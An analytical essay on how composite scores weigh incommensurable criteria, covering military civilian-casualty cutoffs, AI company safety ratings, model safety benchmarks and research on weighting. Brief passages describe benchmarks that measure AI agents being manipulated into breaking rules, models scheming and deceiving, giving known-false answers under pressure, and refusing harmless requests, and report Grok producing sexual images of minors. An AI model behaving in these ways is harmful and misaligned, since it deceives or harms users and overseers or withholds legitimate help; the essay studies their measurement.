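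A cutoff of 30 expected deaths would not stop a local commander from approving a strike on an abandoned radio mast that was expected to kill 29 people, although the strike would be plainly unlawful. A strike expected to kill 31 people might be lawful if it would end a siege, but it would need approval from Washington. The cutoff is not a hard limit, because senior officials can approve strikes above it.

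The known American values come largely from leaks and testimony collected by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal. The cutoff was reportedly 30 expected civilian deaths during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. At other times it was zero, so any expected civilian death required senior approval. Drinkall warns against reading moral change into these differences, since the values depended on the theatre, the period and the mission. The Pentagon had dropped the cutoff from its doctrine by 2018, reportedly because it had not worked well.

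A cutoff also depends on an accurate casualty estimate. In Drinkall's simulations, a strike on a bridge has a value of 5, the average of three historical cases. The attack at Grdelica killed at least twice that many because a train arrived. Drinkall acknowledges that his values leave out the time of day, warnings and population density, and he uses them only to compare language models. A real staff that relied on averages like these would refer too few strikes to higher command.

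### Reported limits in Gaza

The most controversial recent numbers come from Israel's war in Gaza. Crawford (2025) cites a New York Times report that, after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, an order from Israel's military leadership let officers risk up to 20 deaths in each airstrike on Hamas. Strikes could still exceed that number during the war. By Crawford's account, a July 2024 strike on the Hamas commander Mohammed Deif killed at least 90 civilians and injured about 300.

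An earlier investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, cited in *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), connected such limits with AI. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that a system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants. They said the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. If that is accurate, these limits were closer to a weight than the American cutoff was, because they rose with the value of the target.

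The Israeli military rejected this account. It said its procedures require it to assess the expected advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that it doesn't strike when the harm would be excessive. It told the New York Times that its rules had changed after the attacks but that its forces had followed the law. In the first weeks of the war, New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) had quoted someone in contact with the military, who said the military estimates collateral damage before strikes.

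Officers can work under a numerical limit and still assess each strike individually. An officer authorised to risk 20 civilian deaths could reject a strike that risked 12 because the target wasn't worth it. The dispute is therefore partly about how officers decided on strikes below the limit. Casualty estimates made before a strike can't settle that, but records of strikes rejected despite being under the limit would be much better evidence.

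The reports are also evidence about whether militaries trade civilian harm against military advantage at a stable rate. In the experiment, published three years before the war, Israeli officers were less tolerant than the other military group. The officers who took part probably did not issue the order, and the scenarios were hypothetical. Still, weights taken from those officers in 2020 would have been a poor guide to what their army was reported to accept at the end of 2023.

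### When the number becomes the judgment

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, argues that numbers like these tend to replace the judgment they were supposed to inform. Proportionality, she says, requires a commander to reason about a particular attack in its circumstances. A cutoff gives the commander a starting figure, and people's judgments stay close to the figure they start from, which psychologists call anchoring. With a cutoff of 20, a strike with 15 expected deaths may look moderate before anyone has considered what it would achieve. Commanders also shift their attention from avoiding harm to staying under the cutoff, although the law requires them to take precautions first and weigh only the harm that remains.

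This habit of mind predates AI. Dorsey traces it back at least to the scoring of hamlets in Vietnam. AI recommendations add speed and volume. Commanders who see a short list of plans may not know which alternatives the software discarded, and they may assume it accounted for everything relevant. Under time pressure, they are also more likely to accept its recommendations without checking them. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. If ten commanders had shared the approvals around the clock, each commander would have had about 14 minutes per target, though staffs had probably prepared many of the targets in advance.

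In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that software calculates probabilities while legal judgment concerns what people ought to do, and that a user can treat the first as the second without noticing. For example, a system might flag a disabled civilian as a threat because of an unusual way of walking, and an officer who shared the assumptions built into it would be unlikely to catch the error. But Greipl thinks AI could also help protect civilians, mostly in decisions made well away from the front line, and rejects the ideal of a perfectly rational human decision-maker assumed in much of the legal debate.

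That ideal is the most vulnerable part of Dorsey's argument. She compares numerical procedures with careful human judgment, but the experiment found that experts exercising their judgment don't agree, and the biases Slovic and Cohen describe would affect a commander who had never seen a cutoff. Removing the number doesn't guarantee that anyone will deliberate. A cutoff at least forces a second, more senior person to look at the worst strikes, and the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn explains that the American cutoff values existed to prompt that review, not to define what was lawful. Numbers also make a policy easier to criticise. The reported limit of 20 caused an outcry largely because it was a number, and journalists would have much less to find if an army relaxed an unwritten standard by the same amount.

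This is a good defence of a number that triggers a review but a much less convincing one of a number that ends a review, and fast software can turn the first kind into the second. A system that ranks plans partly by how soon they can start will favour plans that need no higher approval, and so plans that fall just under the cutoff. If the cutoff is 20 expected deaths, the system could recommend 100 strikes with 15 expected deaths each, 1,500 in total, and no senior official would have to review any of them, even though a single strike with 21 would require review.

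The Yugoslavia tribunal suggested in a January 2000 judgment that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together break the law. The committee on the NATO bombing was more cautious. It thought that lawful attacks don't become a crime merely because there are many of them, and it took the judgment to mean that all the civilian victims should be weighed against the goals of the campaign. Whatever the legal position, a military could easily add a second cutoff for the running total over a day or a week, so that many small strikes would also reach a senior commander.

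Dorsey would rather train commanders to compare a proposed attack with past ones, including what planners expected and what actually happened. This comparison suits values that people can rank but not measure, because a commander can judge that an attack is harder to justify than an earlier one without setting an exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage. It would also expose casualty estimates that are regularly too low. But it depends on militaries investigating the harm they cause and recording it honestly, and US Africa Command stopped sharing its assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

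## Composite scores in AI safety leaderboards

Organisations that rank AI on safety also have to combine measures that have no common unit, such as how well a company protects whistleblowers and how readily a model answers questions about viruses. Some score companies, mostly on their documents and conduct, while others score models by running them through fixed sets of prompts.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

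The best-known company ranking is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades, each in the domains closest to their own expertise. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. With D for the average of the reviewers' grades in a domain,

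overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + ... + D₆) / 6.

The table gives the results for the top three companies. The third column shows what each indicator's share of the overall score would be if reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally.

| Domain | Indicators | Share per indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 2.8% | C+ | C+ | C+ |
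| Current harms | 9 | 1.9% | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4.2% | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4.2% | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4.2% | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1.7% | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall score | 37 | | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** |

Because the domains have equal weight, a company that improved from D to B in information sharing could fall from B to D in existential safety and keep the same overall score. It could achieve much of the improvement by publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and signing voluntary codes. The fall could mean that it had stopped checking whether its models were misbehaving inside the company.

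One indicator records whether a company answered the Institute's own questionnaire, and another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. At equal weights, these two would together make up 3.3 percent of the overall score, compared with 4.2 percent for a company's entire strategy against existential risk. Someone who thinks a prohibition would be a mistake would want to remove the second indicator or reverse its scoring.

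Reviewers, however, applied what the Institute calls "discretionary weights" to the indicators, emphasising whatever they thought most critical. The Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much of one indicator a reviewer would give up for another. A reviewer who graded by overall impression may not have had a fixed rate for such trade-offs.

A large advantage of discretion over a fixed formula is that a reviewer can let a single terrible fact decide a grade. xAI got an F for current harms after reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of minors on a large scale. Under a formula with nine equally weighted indicators, that record could have lowered xAI's domain score by at most a ninth of the maximum. The reviewer's discretion works roughly like a veto in ELECTRE, but readers can't see the threshold or whether it is the same for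 every company. The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose weights and keeping the grades consistent.

### What the military indicator can change

The 2026 edition added two indicators to current harms, covering serious safety incidents and military use. The military indicator covers two separate questions, how far a company supplies AI for purposes such as targeting and surveillance, and what policies and safeguards govern that work. A reviewer who objects to any military work and one who objects only to careless military work could both give a low grade to a company with weak safeguards, but they would disagree about a company with strong safeguards.

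At equal weights, military use would carry 1/54 of the overall score, so raising a company from the worst possible grade on it to the best would add 4.3/54, or about 0.08 points. That couldn't change the order of the top three, since Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27. It could change the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart. It could also change a company's letter grade. The Institute's scorecard rounds down, so Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+. A rise from F to C+ on military use alone would have added the 0.04 points Anthropic needed to be the only company with a B−.

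Reviewers could also have given the indicator far more weight. If all of them had given Anthropic an F for current harms because of its military work and left the other grades unchanged, Anthropic's overall score would have dropped to about 2.2, just behind OpenAI's. It could not have dropped below Google DeepMind's, because the current harms domain is only a sixth of the total.

Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the strike on the school in Minab, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Asked about Anthropic's possible role, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic still received the highest grade of any company for current harms, partly because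 of its good benchmark results and its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

According to the Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. xAI has committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints", and Mistral builds defence applications while disclaiming responsibility for how customers deploy them. If reviewers ignored military use for those two, the indicator had a positive weight for Anthropic and a weight of zero for them. It would then have lowered the score of a company with some restrictions without affecting companies with fewer. Reviewers may have considered military use for the other companies without saying so, but this cannot be checked because the grades are confidential.

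Comparing editions doesn't help much either, because the evidence, the indicators and the panel have all changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which had no military indicator, gave Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. All three scores have since fallen slightly. OpenAI's fell by 0.03, which lowered its grade on the scorecard from a C+ to a C, although the accompanying text still gives it a C+.

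### Other company ratings, and an objection from Mistral

AI Lab Watch, a site by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, published its weights, so readers who disagree with them can change them and recalculate the scores. This is impossible with the Index's discretionary weights. The drawback is that the scores follow the published formula even when a company does something Stein-Perlman didn't anticipate. He last updated the site in September 2025, so it misses more than a year of changes at the companies.

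SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks, which are their written policies for managing the risks of advanced models. It assesses how a company identifies, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Because of this narrower scope, SaferAI doesn't have to weigh a framework against, for example, a lawsuit over a user's death. But a good rating is little evidence that the company follows its own framework.

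These ratings aren't fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the safety frameworks domain, though the institute's own reviewers did the scoring. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research. If all three rank the same company first, that is weaker confirmation than if they had investigated separately.

Mistral, which came last in the Index with 0.33, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the ranking's approach penalises open-source efforts. Its customers can download its models and build in the safety controls they need. Mistral also described a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" as a risk in itself, but no domain of the Index gives credit for avoiding that risk.

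The Index penalises openness in at least one indicator, which grades whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training. This is very hard to prevent once people can download the model. At equal weights, a perfect grade on that indicator would add at most 0.08 to Mistral's score, and Mistral would still be last. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which also release models for download, scored 0.88 and 0.87. Mistral has not published a safety framework and did not answer the survey, so its openness probably explains only a small part of its result.

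### Averaging tests of models

Four of the nine indicators for current harms come from benchmarks that score models, so a company's grade partly depends on trade-offs that other organisations have already made. One of those organisations is the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. As described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, its Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

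- How useful a model is for answering dual-use virology questions, which have both peaceful and dangerous applications.
- How easily attackers can get an AI agent to break its rules.
- How far a model's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy on hard academic questions.
- How easily pressure makes it give answers it knows to be false.
- How much it schemes and deceives in text-based scenarios.
- How often it does intentional harm in text adventure games.

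Each test has a weight of one sixth, so a point on any of them offsets a point on any other. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90 percent on every academic question and it gets 30 percent right, a gap of 60 points. Its successor is just as confident but gets 70 percent right, so the gap falls to 20. If the successor's usefulness on the virology questions also rose by 40 points, the two changes would cancel out, and it would have the same Risk Index despite giving more help with dangerous biology.

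Few people would choose that trade-off if asked directly. The index summarizes six quite different warning signs, and a defender could reasonably say that nobody should use it to approve a model for a biology laboratory. But the Center for AI Safety also used the average to name Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model in late 2025, with a score of 33.6. A model that scored 100 on two of the tests and almost 0 on the other four would get about the same average, though whether it was equally safe would depend on which two tests had the high scores.

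*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, covers more ordinary misuse. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran 24 models on five existing benchmarks, which cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They wanted to standardise a field in which developers mostly reported their own choice of tests. They cite a finding that, by March 2024, developers and evaluators had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 on leading models.

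In a plain average of the five benchmarks, some would now barely affect the ranking, like the recovery tests in EmbodiedGovBench. Stanford AIMS Lab classes *XSTest*, *HarmBench* and *SimpleSafetyTests* as saturated, which usually means that most models score too close to the top for the benchmark to separate them. The ranking then depends more on the other two, one of which measures social bias in answering questions, so a ranking that began as a broad survey of harms may now depend largely on bias.

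AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, turns a model's rate of unsafe responses into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Most of the grades are relative to other models. The 2024 trial version, described in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*, rated a model "moderate risk" if it did about as badly as the best accessible models and "high risk" if it did at least four times worse. Only the top grade had an absolute standard, which was at most one unsafe response in a thousand.

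If the reference models gave unsafe responses 2 percent of the time, a system with the same rate would get a moderate grade. If better reference models later lowered that figure to 0.5 percent, the same system would be graded high risk without having changed. This is the weakness of local scales again, but here it serves a purpose because a relative grade keeps pressure on developers to match the best systems. MLCommons warns that a good grade means lower risk than the reference models on the hazards tested, not freedom from risk.

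### Refusing too much and refusing too little

Several of these benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model can get a perfect score on such a test by refusing everything, so other benchmarks measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Averaging the two kinds of benchmark combines scores where improving one usually worsens the other.

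Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how strongly. They ran up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions, then applied a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. It treats the probability of a safe response as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability on that benchmark, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With an estimate of θ for each model on each benchmark, the researchers could check which benchmarks agreed.

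HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, correlated negatively with both, at −0.77 and −0.67. The average of the three correlations was −0.18. When the researchers reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that it rewarded refusals, the average rose to 0.78. With only 25 questions per model, they could then reproduce the combined score's ranking with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79 before the reversal.

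The reversed version is statistically a better measure, but it measures strictness, and a strict model isn't necessarily safe. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that four invented models refuse on two tests and the percentage of harmless requests they answer on a third.

| Model | Refuses harmful, test 1 | Refuses harmful, test 2 | Answers harmless | Plain average | Average with third test reversed |
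|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 | **100.0** |
| Strict | 98 | 96 | 40 | 78.0 | 84.7 |
| Balanced | 90 | 88 | 80 | **86.0** | 66.0 |
| Lenient | 60 | 58 | 98 | 72.0 | 40.0 |

The reversed score ranks the useless model first, while the plain average favors the balanced model, as most people probably would. But the average's trade-off rate depends on the number of tests of each kind. With two tests of refusal and one of over-refusal, refusing one more percent of harmful requests offsets refusing two more percent of harmless ones. With a third refusal test, it would offset refusing three more percent of harmless ones, and a model that refused everything would score 75.

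A negative correlation is therefore no reason to avoid combining the tests, any more than it would be for speed and civilian harm. The weights hardly matter if two tests agree closely, but if they conflict, somebody has to decide how many people with innocent questions a model may turn away to stop one more person with a harmful one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly write that any combined score "encodes a substantive choice" about how to value these outcomes. They recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any total.

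They also found that the benchmarks measure more than refusal. Three factors explained 77 percent of the variation among models, and a single factor explained 47 percent. One of the three, truthfulness, was almost uncorrelated with strictness about refusals (a correlation of 0.01). The researchers named the factors based on their own interpretation, and they consider the evidence for at least two factors stronger than the evidence for exactly three.

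A newer safety index, introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. It openly gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because of the nature of the harms. If refusals had three quarters of the weight in a weighted arithmetic mean, for example, a gain of one percentage point in harmful requests refused would offset a loss of three points in harmless requests answered. Artificial Analysis starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgment. That makes it easier to agree on which requests a model should refuse, but how much weight to give refusals is still a matter of judgment.

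Scale Labs' FORTRESS benchmark gives each model two separate scores, an average risk score on adversarial prompts and an over-refusal score on 500 benign ones. A hospital and a children's website could reasonably choose different models based on the same two scores.

### Pass, fail and how bad the failure was

Most benchmarks also set how much one failure counts relative to another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79 percent) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. On a pass-or-fail test, helping someone write an insulting message can count as much as helping someone make a nerve agent. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

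A failing mark may not indicate a failure of safety. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that a benchmark that records only "refused" or "answered" can't show whether a model was safe, over-cautious, incapable or confused about the instruction. A model that can't explain how to make a weapon can get the same mark as one that can but declines, although the difference matters for predicting how their successors will behave.

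Pass rates also give rare and common requests equal weight. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. They illustrate this with the old model Claude 3 Haiku and a large collection of real conversations.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answered, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
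| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column follows the paper's formula, but the printed results for the bottom two rows don't, probably because of a mistake. The model refuses sexual requests more reliably than violent ones, yet it answers about six times as many sexual requests. Ranking the categories by this column would still treat an erotic story as equal to advice on self-harm, so a sensible total also needs a weight for severity.

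To show how this might work, Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They took four levels of severity from an established clinical scale and, with the help of experts, gave them values of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One case at the top level therefore counts as much as ten cases two levels below it. A clinician could dispute that ratio, but the values are at least published for clinicians to see.

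Their results also show why a score should suit the decision it informs. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, OpenAI's model had an estimated burden of potential harm about 14 times that of Anthropic's. Both gave inadequate responses in 12.5 percent of cases, but the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59 percent and Claude's at 3 percent. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first should consider the total burden, but that score would mislead a parent choosing a chatbot for one child, because it rises with the number of other users.

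### The case for one number

The many value judgments in a composite score are an argument against publishing one, and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, comes close to that position. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 17 benchmarks, each in its own units, such as the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will succeed. That chance was 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An engineer can use these figures directly. But someone comparing 78 model reports on up to 17 measures will have to combine them, and their method will probably be less careful than a published formula.

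A single grade is also much easier for outsiders to understand and repeat. The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) aimed, among other things, to encourage better safety practices and help the public tell genuine safety measures from empty claims. A journalist can report in one sentence that no company got more than a C+. Few would try to do the same with 37 indicators for nine companies, so a company's poor result on one indicator is unlikely to make the news.

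Some evidence suggests that companies pay attention to the Index. Five of the nine answered the latest survey, Mistral publicly disputed its grade, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But American and European legal deadlines were also approaching, so these responses can't all be credited to the Index. Its influence also has clear limits. xAI stopped answering the survey, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

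Pressure to raise a total score may also push companies towards the improvements that take the least effort. The Institute lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, are worthwhile and easy to carry out. Working out how to control systems more capable than people would take far more effort, and it would raise the score in only one of six domains.

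Publishing the component scores beside the total keeps most of the benefit. The Institute publishes its domain results, but as letter grades, so readers who prefer other weights can recalculate the totals only roughly. The grades still show that Meta, which came fourth of nine overall, got an F for existential safety, as did all five companies below it.

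## When changing the weights changes the ranking

A well-known body of research in psychology suggests that the order will often stay the same when readers recalculate a composite score with their own weights. If it does, they are wasting their time.

### The evidence that weights hardly matter

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with weighted sums. Dawes and a colleague had also tried 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, requiring only that every criterion count in the right direction. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

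| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (Oregon) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights beat the human judges in all three studies, and equal weights beat carefully fitted ones in two. Fitting the weights clearly helped only in the first study, which had 861 patients to learn from. Dawes concluded that the trick is to know which variables to look at and then to add them up.

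Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gave a mathematical reason. If all variables are in standard scores and the best weights for predicting an outcome lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, replacing each weight with 0.5 loses, on average, about 2 percent of the outcome's variance per criterion. The paper gives half that figure, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

### Why it fails when criteria conflict

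Wainer's advice applies only when more is always better on every criterion and the criteria are positively correlated. Dawes likewise says the result holds as long as the correlations aren't negative.

The reason is easiest to see with two criteria, X and Y, in standard scores. One analyst gives X twice the weight of Y, and another does the reverse. If the correlation between X and Y is r, the correlation between the two analysts' totals is

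(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.36 |

When options that score well on X also tend to score well on Y, moving weight between X and Y changes the ranking little. When the correlation between X and Y is −0.8, the two analysts' totals are uncorrelated, and when it is more negative, the analysts tend to rank the options in opposite orders.

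Test scores and college grades are both signs of academic ability, so they usually rise together. Speed and civilian safety are separate goals that often conflict, because a staff in a hurry has less time to check who is in a building or wait for people to leave. The studies in the table also had an outcome, such as grades, for testing which weights predicted best, but there is no later outcome for testing how many hours of delay a life is worth.

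Criteria also conflict more often among the options people end up choosing between. Suppose a staff compares many plans on speed and civilian harm and drops every plan that another beats on both. Of any two plans left, the faster one must be worse for civilians, since otherwise the staff would have dropped the slower one. The two criteria therefore rank the shortlist in opposite orders, no matter how closely they agreed across the full list.

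Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found that the correlation between a mathematics benchmark and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, was about 0.5 across 4,576 AI models but −0.64 across a selection of 188 better-known ones. They attribute the reversal largely to differences in model size. They also prove that no weighted sum of two criteria can have a correlation above √((1 + r)/2) with both, where r is the correlation between the criteria. The limit is 0.42 when r is −0.64, so any weighted sum of these two benchmarks is a poor guide to at least one of the two abilities.

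Dawes's favourite example comes from Denver, where in 1974 the police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an armed person from firing back. Civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones and found a bullet that was better than the standard one on all three criteria. The city adopted it.

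People did not need weights to prefer that bullet to the old one. But Dawes mentions in a footnote that no other bullet beat any of eight bullets on both stopping power and harm, and the choice among those eight did depend on the weights. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weighting gave about two thirds of the total weight to nearly a single criterion. Someone who cared more about police officers' safety could reasonably have chosen another of the eight.

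### The break-even weight

For any two options, an analyst can work out exactly how far a weight must move before their order changes. With the staff's weights of 0.5 for success, 0.3 for speed and 0.2 for civilian harm, Plan A beats Plan B. Let w be the weight on civilian harm, and keep success and speed in the ratio 5 to 3, so that they share the remaining 1 − w. On those two criteria together, Plan A leads by

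(5/8)·0.05 + (3/8)·0.50 = 0.21875,

and on civilian harm it trails by 0.35. The totals are equal when

0.21875·(1 − w) = 0.35·w,

which gives w = 0.385. This is the break-even weight. Below it Plan A wins, and above it Plan B does.

The same calculation for the other two weights gives very different results.

| Criterion | Current weight | Plan B wins if the weight is |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.50 | (never) |
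| Speed | 0.30 | below 0.114 |
| Civilian harm | 0.20 | above 0.385 |

Each row keeps the other two weights in their present ratio. Success has the largest weight, but changing it alone can't alter the order, because the plans hardly differ on success and Plan A is ahead on the other two criteria combined. Staff who disagree over whether success should have a weight of 0.5 or 0.6 would therefore still get the same ranking of these two plans. Two officers who want weights of 0.25 and 0.35 for civilian harm would also get the same ranking, but two who want 0.35 and 0.42 would get different ones.

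Few people have a considered opinion on whether the weight should be above 0.385, so it helps to convert the weight to trade-off rates. At the break-even weight, an hour saved offsets half an expected death, and a percentage point of success offsets a fifth of one. The twelve hours Plan A saves offset six deaths and its five additional percentage points offset one, which balances its seven additional deaths. The staff can ask the commander whether she would accept one more expected death to finish two hours sooner. If she would not, and she accepts the rate for success, she should choose Plan B.

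The rate is also better to report because it doesn't depend on the scales. If the scale for deaths ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 20, the break-even weight would drop to 0.238, but an hour would still offset half a death at that weight.

It does depend on what the analyst holds fixed, which is why the tie came at 0.375 deaths per hour when a percentage point of success was worth half a death. In general, Plan A wins when

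12·h + 5·s > 7,

where h is the number of deaths that an hour offsets and s is the number that a percentage point of success offsets. A commander who finds even these rates too abstract can consider the whole exchange at once: twelve hours and five percentage points for seven lives.

### Stated weight and actual influence

A criterion can have a large weight and still have little effect on the order. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a criterion's influence by how much less the total scores would vary, on average, if that criterion were held fixed. With y for the total and x for the criterion, it is

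S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y),

where E[y | x] is the average total among options with a given value of x. If the relationship is a straight line, S is simply the square of the correlation between the criterion and the total.

In one example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, all expressed as standard scores. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and are uncorrelated with publications. Teaching and administration then each have an influence of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that research counts for about a third as much as teaching.

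Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps in published rankings. In the 2008 university ranking of the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students was meant to represent teaching quality and had a weight of 0.20, but by their measure its share of the total influence was 0.09. Employers' opinions had a weight of 0.10, but their share works out at about 0.24.

Changing the weights often can't give indicators their stated importance. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would do so in five indices, and in four of them at least one weight had to be negative.

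Conflict between criteria can eliminate a criterion's influence. Suppose a tool scores many plans in standard scores, with weights of 0.5 for success, 0.3 for speed and 0.2 for civilian safety, and that success is unrelated to the other two criteria. If speed and civilian safety have a correlation of −0.6, the influence of civilian safety is about 0.001. If the correlation is below −2/3, plans with higher totals are on average worse for civilians, even though civilian safety still has a weight of 0.2. An official who said that the software gives civilian harm a weight of 20 percent would be correct but would mislead most listeners.

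The tool's developers need not adjust the weights until influence matches them, because influence depends on which plans are on the list. If every plan had about the same number of expected deaths, civilian harm would have almost no influence on the order, and raising its weight to compensate would change, for no good reason, how many hours a death offsets. Paruolo and colleagues are concerned with indices whose makers present weights as importance. For a score that ranks plans, the commander should approve the trade-off rates, and the influence figures are most useful as a warning about how the tool behaves over many decisions.

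### Sampling many sets of weights

When people can't agree on weights, an analyst can try thousands of sets and report how often each option comes first. With three criteria, the simplest method treats all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1 as equally likely. For Plans A and B, the analyst can calculate exactly what share of these sets puts each plan first.

| Weight sets sampled | Plan A first | Plan B first |
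|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 36% |
| Only those with at least as much weight on civilian harm as on speed | 28% | 72% |
| All, with deaths scored from 0 to 10 | 46% | 54% |

The first row shows that Plan A ranks first under 64 percent of the possible weight sets, including some that give civilian harm no weight. It doesn't show that Plan A is 64 percent likely to be the right choice. Ruling out weight sets that nobody on the staff would defend, or changing a scale, can reverse the result. Sampling is therefore good for showing that a choice depends on the weights, but the percentages reflect value judgments about which weights to include and how likely to make them.

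Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, applies the method to language models at MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation. Steinle compares the sampled weight sets to members of a hiring panel who each recommend one candidate, with the job going to the candidate recommended most often. A user who cares most about one quality can make the method more likely to sample weight sets that favour it. In an example with eight scores per model, Llama-2 came first with equal weights and with weights that stressed avoiding toxic language, while GPT-4 came first with weights that stressed robustness.

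Steinle also found that about half of the models that no other model beat on every criterion never came first, even after 100 million draws. This can happen to a balanced option. If one plan scores 1 and 0 on two criteria, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both, the third can't win a weighted sum, because one of the others always gets at least 0.5. Staff who kept only the plans that came first at least once would discard the third plan. It loses because the scores are added, not because of the weights, since a weighted product with equal weights would put it first.

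### How stable AI rankings are

The largest recent test of an AI leaderboard only partly supports the objection. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models that anyone can download. The leader changed in 38 percent of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader still changed in 12 percent of draws when the weights were clustered close to equal.

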